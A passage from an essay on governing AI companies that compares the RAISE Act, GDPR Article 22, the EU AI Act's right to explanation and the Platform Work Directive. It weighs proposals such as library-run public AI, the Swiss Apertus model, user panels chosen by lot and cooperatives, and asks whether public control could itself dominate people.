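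New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and give companies only 72 hours to report an incident. An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors could discover broken promises that nobody outside the company would otherwise notice. None of these laws would let the bookkeeper contest the closure of her account, a higher price or a biased list of vacancies. They give ordinary users some public information but no way to appeal, and users help make the rules only as voters.

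European law does more for individuals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, generally forbids decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows exceptions if the person consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand that a human step in and can contest the decision.

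Courts have made Article 22 harder for companies to avoid. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a bank or ministry can't always avoid the rule by having a clerk approve the result. The same year, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human reviewers had played little more than a symbolic part in some of Uber's decisions to remove drivers. But Article 22 can't stop a bad decision in which a person plays a real part, and it doesn't help someone who objects to a general rule about what an assistant will discuss.

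Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. Someone seriously harmed by a decision based on a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit, can ask the organisation that used it what part the system played. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027, so people may have to wait before they can make much use of the right. Even then, an office could comply with Article 86 by explaining every refusal clearly, without ever changing one, so the explanation would help only claimants who could appeal under another law.

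The EU's Platform Work Directive comes closest to providing all four protections, though only for people such as Uber drivers and Deliveroo riders. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and workers in any country that missed the deadline may have to wait for some of its benefits. The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to answer. If the decision breached the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before making major changes to their automated systems.

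This would have helped the drivers who lost their accounts without warning. But the platform conducts the first review itself, so a worker who wants an independent decision has to go to court. Consultation also doesn't give workers a veto, so a platform can usually still cut its drivers' rates after consulting them, as long as it follows any minimum wage and other employment laws that apply.

### Libraries, public models and seats on the board

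These gaps have led some people to propose new institutions instead of new rules for existing companies. Stanger wants AI systems to meet four conditions. Users would have to prove who and where they are before using dangerous capabilities, but everything else would be open to all. Operators could prove what software they were running but could not read what users did with it. Local bodies would run their own systems and connect them through shared standards. Users could take their history with them when they left, as they can with a phone number.

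She would start with libraries because the public trusts them and local people already govern them. The United States has roughly 9,000 public libraries, which share catalogues and lend to one another without any company controlling the network. She puts the cost of the full national system at $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. The yearly cost would be about 2% of what she says the biggest cloud companies will spend on infrastructure in 2026.

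The comparison shows that the country could afford the system, but not that people would choose it over a more capable model. A library board may also lack the expertise to notice that its system is biased. Stanger rejects universities as governors because many depend on AI companies for computing power, but her libraries would not be fully independent of the industry either. For a republican, her most important promise is local government, although she says portability is what turns the other promises into rights. But portability, like the markets Taylor defends, gives users no say over terms that all providers share.

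A government can also build a model itself and give it away. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with published parameters, training data and methods. Anyone with suitable computers can run and inspect it, so the Swiss government would find it hard to take back. This avoids much of the danger of a ministry-run national assistant. But the larger version has 70 billion parameters, far short of the most capable models, and keeping up with the leading companies would cost taxpayers much more. California's SB 53 requires the state to plan a public computing cluster, called CalCompute, but the law provided no money to build one.

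A third possibility is to leave AI with companies but change who runs them. German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, though the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who has the casting vote in a tie. An AI company's employees might use such seats to block a reckless release. They would protect the bookkeeper less reliably, because they may own shares in the company and gain when it charges her more.

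Users would need representatives of their own. Elections among hundreds of millions of customers would probably attract few voters and many organised campaigns. A company could instead choose a few hundred users by lot, as Taiwan's government did to discuss fake advertisements, but give them the power to reject changes to the firm limits in its model rules. Waiting for their approval could be dangerous if the company had just discovered that criminals were abusing a model, so the law could let it make urgent changes at once and require the panel's approval within a month. Unlike the Oversight Board, the panel would have to be established by law so that the company could not dissolve it.

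Others would also change ownership. Maas and Moreno Inglés discuss Trebor Scholz's proposal that workers and users should own online platforms as cooperatives, and James Muldoon's plan for public ownership at local, regional, national and global levels, using the smallest level that works. They concede that Muldoon's plan still lacks a clear path to success. Members of a cooperative would have the most say in its rules, but a cooperative would struggle to raise the billions of dollars that the best models cost. Cooperative ownership therefore seems more practical for services built on open-weight models, such as an app for drivers, than for training the models themselves.

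### Whether the public becomes the new master

Any institution powerful enough to control an AI company might abuse its power. A regulator that can order a company to change its model could use that power to silence the government's critics. A library board that decides which records its AI may read could hide a scandal involving a local family. Under Stanger's plan, someone would also have to check the identity of people who want the dangerous capabilities, and could shut out those they disliked.

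Some critics think republicans can't solve this problem. The encyclopedia cites Ruth Kinna and Alex Prichard, who argue that relying on the state is inconsistent with non-domination. It also raises a difficulty with the claim that each citizen has a fair share of control over the state, because fairness is a moral idea and Pettit wanted to define domination without one. Simpson's argument that nobody can be free without relying on other people's virtue adds to the difficulty.

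These objections show that public control can't remove all domination, but they don't show that it is no better than control by a company. The voters who share control of a regulator have different interests and can replace the people in charge, while users can't replace a chief executive. A regulator also has to meet the same four tests as the company. The secret framework under the June 2026 executive order would fail most of them for ordinary citizens, who can't see its rules. A public agency that published its rules, gave reasons, and could lose in court would do much better.

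The kind of power the public body holds also matters. Suppose a tribunal can order the provider to reopen the bookkeeper's account but can't close anyone's. It can disappoint her by deciding wrongly, but it can't take away anything she would have had without the tribunal. Most of the protection users need against AI companies could come from bodies like this, which can only undo interference.

Dangerous models are an exception, because somebody may have to stop a release before it does harm. An official could abuse that power, so each order blocking a release could lapse after a few weeks unless a court renewed it, much as Stanger's library systems would shut down unless their boards voted to keep them. The court could examine secret evidence in private and still publish its decision. The company would lose some sales while it waited, but the official would have to persuade somebody who didn't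 work for the government.
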